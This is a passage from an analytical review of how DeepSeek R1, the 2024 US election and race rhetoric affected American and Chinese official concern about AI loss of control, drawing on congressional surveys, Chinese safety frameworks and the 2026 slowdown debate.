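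*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collected statements acknowledging extreme risks from prominent people in both countries. Because it sought out such statements, it shows that this concern existed before R1 but not how common it was. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* adds that in the United States, talk of AI as a national contest was already making it harder to criticize the industry in the hearings of 2023 and 2024. Bei Zhang's *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (2025) analyzed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on the Chinese social network Weibo, but the posts end in January 2025, just as R1 appeared. Institutions wrote mainly about complying with the rules, while ordinary users were often satirical, so a study's findings depend heavily on whose words it counts.

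The best figures for Congress come from *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them for awareness of artificial general intelligence, concern about existential risk and focus on China. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The post lists 21 members who take artificial general intelligence seriously, and the concerns of the ten Democrats, ten Republicans and one independent, Bernie Sanders, differ by party.

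| Members who take artificial general intelligence seriously | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| at least some concern about safety | 10 | 4 |
| worried only or mainly about losing to China | 1 | 6 |

The writer acknowledges that the numbers are small and the scores are noisy. A commenter who works in politics warned that members often say they care about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Still, the pattern supports the idea that the election mattered. If Republicans who think about advanced AI tend to see it as a contest with China, a Republican victory would make that view more common in government even if no one changed their mind.

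The only Democrat in the second row is Elissa Slotkin, who later called for a pause in AI development. Either her view changed or the models misjudged it. A single survey isn't enough to determine which, and it provides even less evidence about what members thought before R1.

A better study could use the parties to separate the two causes. Suppose that Republicans mentioned loss of control 20 times per million words in 2024 and 8 times in 2025, while Democrats went from 20 to 17. These numbers are invented. If DeepSeek affected both parties equally and the election affected only Republicans, then:

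DeepSeek's effect = 17 − 20 = −3

the election's effect = (8 − 20) − (−3) = −9

On these figures, the election would account for three quarters of the Republican decline. The assumptions are questionable, since Democrats might talk more about safety because Trump dismisses it. That would make DeepSeek's effect look smaller than it was.

Concern about loss of control is also hard to measure by counting words. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "Safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, the word appeared less often in government documents, but the institute continued its tests. The Action Plan called for research on "control", which a search for "safety" would miss. The usual Chinese term for AI safety also covers security and censorship, so a rising count could reflect stricter control of chatbots' political answers. A researcher would have to read each passage to know which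 danger the speaker meant.

### Whether R1 changed concern in China

China's leadership did not change when R1 was released, but official concern about AI was already growing. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), published five months before R1, found that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Plans for CnAISDA also predated R1.

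R1 could have either raised or lowered concern about loss of control. National pride and the rush to deploy DeepSeek's models might have made warnings unwelcome. But Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders regulate more when they feel technologically strong, so R1 should have made them more ready to deal with AI's dangers. In their study of CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues report that after R1, Beijing put more emphasis on AI as a source of growth and also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks.

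R1 probably did not reduce official Chinese concern about loss of control, though there is less evidence that R1 increased it. Xi Jinping warned the Politburo about AI three months after R1's release, but he could have done so anyway, given the direction of policy in 2024. DeepSeek probably had a clearer influence on concern about the abuse of open-source models. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer found growing official concern about such abuse in Framework 2.0, alongside loss of control. Chinese companies had become the leading suppliers of open-source models over the previous year, largely because of DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the risks had become Beijing's own problem.

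### American race talk and Chinese safety advocates

DeepSeek could also have affected Chinese concern indirectly, by encouraging Americans to talk about a race. The most direct evidence comes from Samm Sacks, who recounted in Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the Action Plan made things very hard for advocates of guardrails. Once the White House had announced a race for global dominance, anyone asking Chinese officials to slow down a domestic company would have to explain why that wouldn't help Washington win.

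Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Sacks and Ng are both close to the Chinese debate, but neither identifies a Chinese rule that officials weakened or delayed because of what Americans said. Framework 2.0 came out less than two months after the Shanghai conference, so Chinese advocates could still get their concerns into official guidance, though not binding rules.

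Events in 2026 allow a better comparison. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes how Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said in June and July that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but they prompted no official response or major debate. In September, Amodei proposed a slowdown in an essay that also warned about the Chinese Communist Party and asked for tighter chip controls. Within days, China's Foreign Ministry called it "fearmongering", and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

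According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and other Americans talk about China, and little of it addressed the merits of a slowdown. They think this was predictable, because the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers the policy proposed alongside it. The two cases also differ in that Amodei's essay won the support of the biggest American labs and was harder for Beijing to ignore. But the contrast is still the best available evidence that hostile language changes how Chinese officials respond to a safety proposal.

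The Sheehan and Zhuang comparison is weaker evidence about DeepSeek. For R1 to have hurt Chinese safety advocates in this way, it must have made Americans talk more about a race, and that talk must then have weakened the advocates. The comparison supports the second step. The first is more doubtful, because American companies had been warning officials about China since 2017 and the White House would probably have written about dominance anyway. DeepSeek made such language more persuasive, so it may be partly to blame, but probably not by much.

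Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, complains that Americans are using China's supposed indifference to safety as an excuse for their own. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, explains that this belief is so common because leaders in each country will assume the other side takes no precautions if they have no information about them.

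In a September 2026 blog post that went viral, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Irene Zhang quotes the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu also says in it that he especially distrusts Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning about competition is nearly identical to that of the American employees who wanted a coordinated slowdown, but he was worried about different dangers. He feared for his job and for a society in which a few companies controlled the best systems.

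### Which country was more worried

Analysts disagree about how the gap between American and Chinese concern changed, partly because they wrote at different times. At the end of 2024, the American government had done more about loss of control than the Chinese government. If Washington then became less concerned and Beijing more so, the gap would have closed and then reopened, with China more concerned. Writers who say in 2025 that the two countries were drifting apart usually mean this reversal.

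Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, came close to saying so in his August 2025 article for TIME. He argued that Chinese leaders treated safety as a condition for rapid progress, while Washington was rushing to outpace them. Besides Xi's warning and the inclusion of AI safety in China's emergency plan, he cited regulators' removal of more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules and noted that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

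Those numbers show that China actively regulates AI, which many Americans had denied. But they are weak evidence of concern about loss of control, since most Chinese rules of the period dealt with content, labeling and data. Tse had better evidence in the statements of Chinese leaders, which he could contrast with Vance's dismissal of safety in Paris. He was probably right on that narrower comparison, since in 2025 China's top leaders talked about AI's dangers more readily than the White House did, although Congress was beginning to discuss them.

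Singer and colleagues, who attributed the government's support for CnAISDA mainly to diplomacy, were more cautious in June 2025. They thought Xi's April speech might reflect the influence of CnAISDA's scientists. Their proposed test was whether China's leaders would make concrete commitments on frontier safety at the Shanghai conference that July. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization, and Chinese companies renewed their voluntary pledges with small additions. By that test, China's leaders had shown more interest in international AI governance than in restricting Chinese companies.

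China Media Project went further, calling the supposed agreement between the two countries "imagined convergence". It was responding partly to Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Its main example was the pledge that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. It usefully warned that "AI safety" has different meanings. But Xi has since spoken explicitly of loss of control, and China's state-affiliated testers have begun checking models for it. The objection is therefore stronger now against claims about binding policy than against claims about what officials recognize as a danger.

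By 2026, reporters were finding that Americans were again more worried about AI than the Chinese. In March, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) described strong optimism among Chinese policymakers and the public. In August, the Times reported that AI systems' attacks on computer networks had made Americans more anxious, while China generally saw AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweighed its risks, according to Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*. When Sanders proposed banning superintelligence in September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for a ban.

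The difference may come from how people in each country interpret new evidence. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Thompson that Americans ask whether every incident means that artificial general intelligence is close. Chinese leaders, in his view, consider each event without that conclusion in mind. They also see AI as a tool for many industries, as the AI+ initiative shows. This would explain why the same news causes less alarm in Beijing. But Chinese concern could rise quickly after an incident in China, since the leaders have no settled theory to defend.

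Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, suggested a more worrying reason for Chinese calm to Thompson. He thinks Chinese companies are more serious about artificial general intelligence than most observers believe, but expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment and security so that they can use the results. That would be a sensible way to save money if the Americans succeed. But a Chinese company could have a dangerous model before there is a solution to copy, especially if it is only a few months behind the Americans.

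Sheehan's July 2026 article suggests why no single ranking of the two countries works. Research on the safety of frontier models is long established in the United States and relatively new in China, but China has far more experience making companies register and test their models. An American researcher may therefore know more about how a system could escape control, while a Chinese regulator is better placed to stop a company from releasing it.

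Several observers nevertheless saw the two elites moving closer by late 2026. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that Western writing on AI risk had found Chinese readers, and that a popular technology account had summarized one of Amodei's essays faithfully and earnestly. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University, argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that talk of competition had hidden serious conversations between Chinese and American experts. The two governments had also agreed to a formal dialogue.

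Sheehan and Zhuang found that most Chinese technology and policy specialists, much like their American counterparts, were skeptical of slowing AI development but didn't reject it outright. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others thought his plan couldn't work. In private conversations, a few influential Chinese policy advisers said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and people who talk to American researchers may be more worried than their colleagues.

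Even if the account is right, the two countries have converged more in their doubts about slowing down than in their fear of losing control of AI. A Chinese adviser who thinks the proposal is an American trick and an American senator who thinks Beijing would cheat can both oppose it, whatever they believe about the danger. China had also started building its own arrangements. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reported that China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union.

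Trump's public language had changed little. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues quoted him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but the evidence was less clear than when R1 came out. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building artificial general intelligence.
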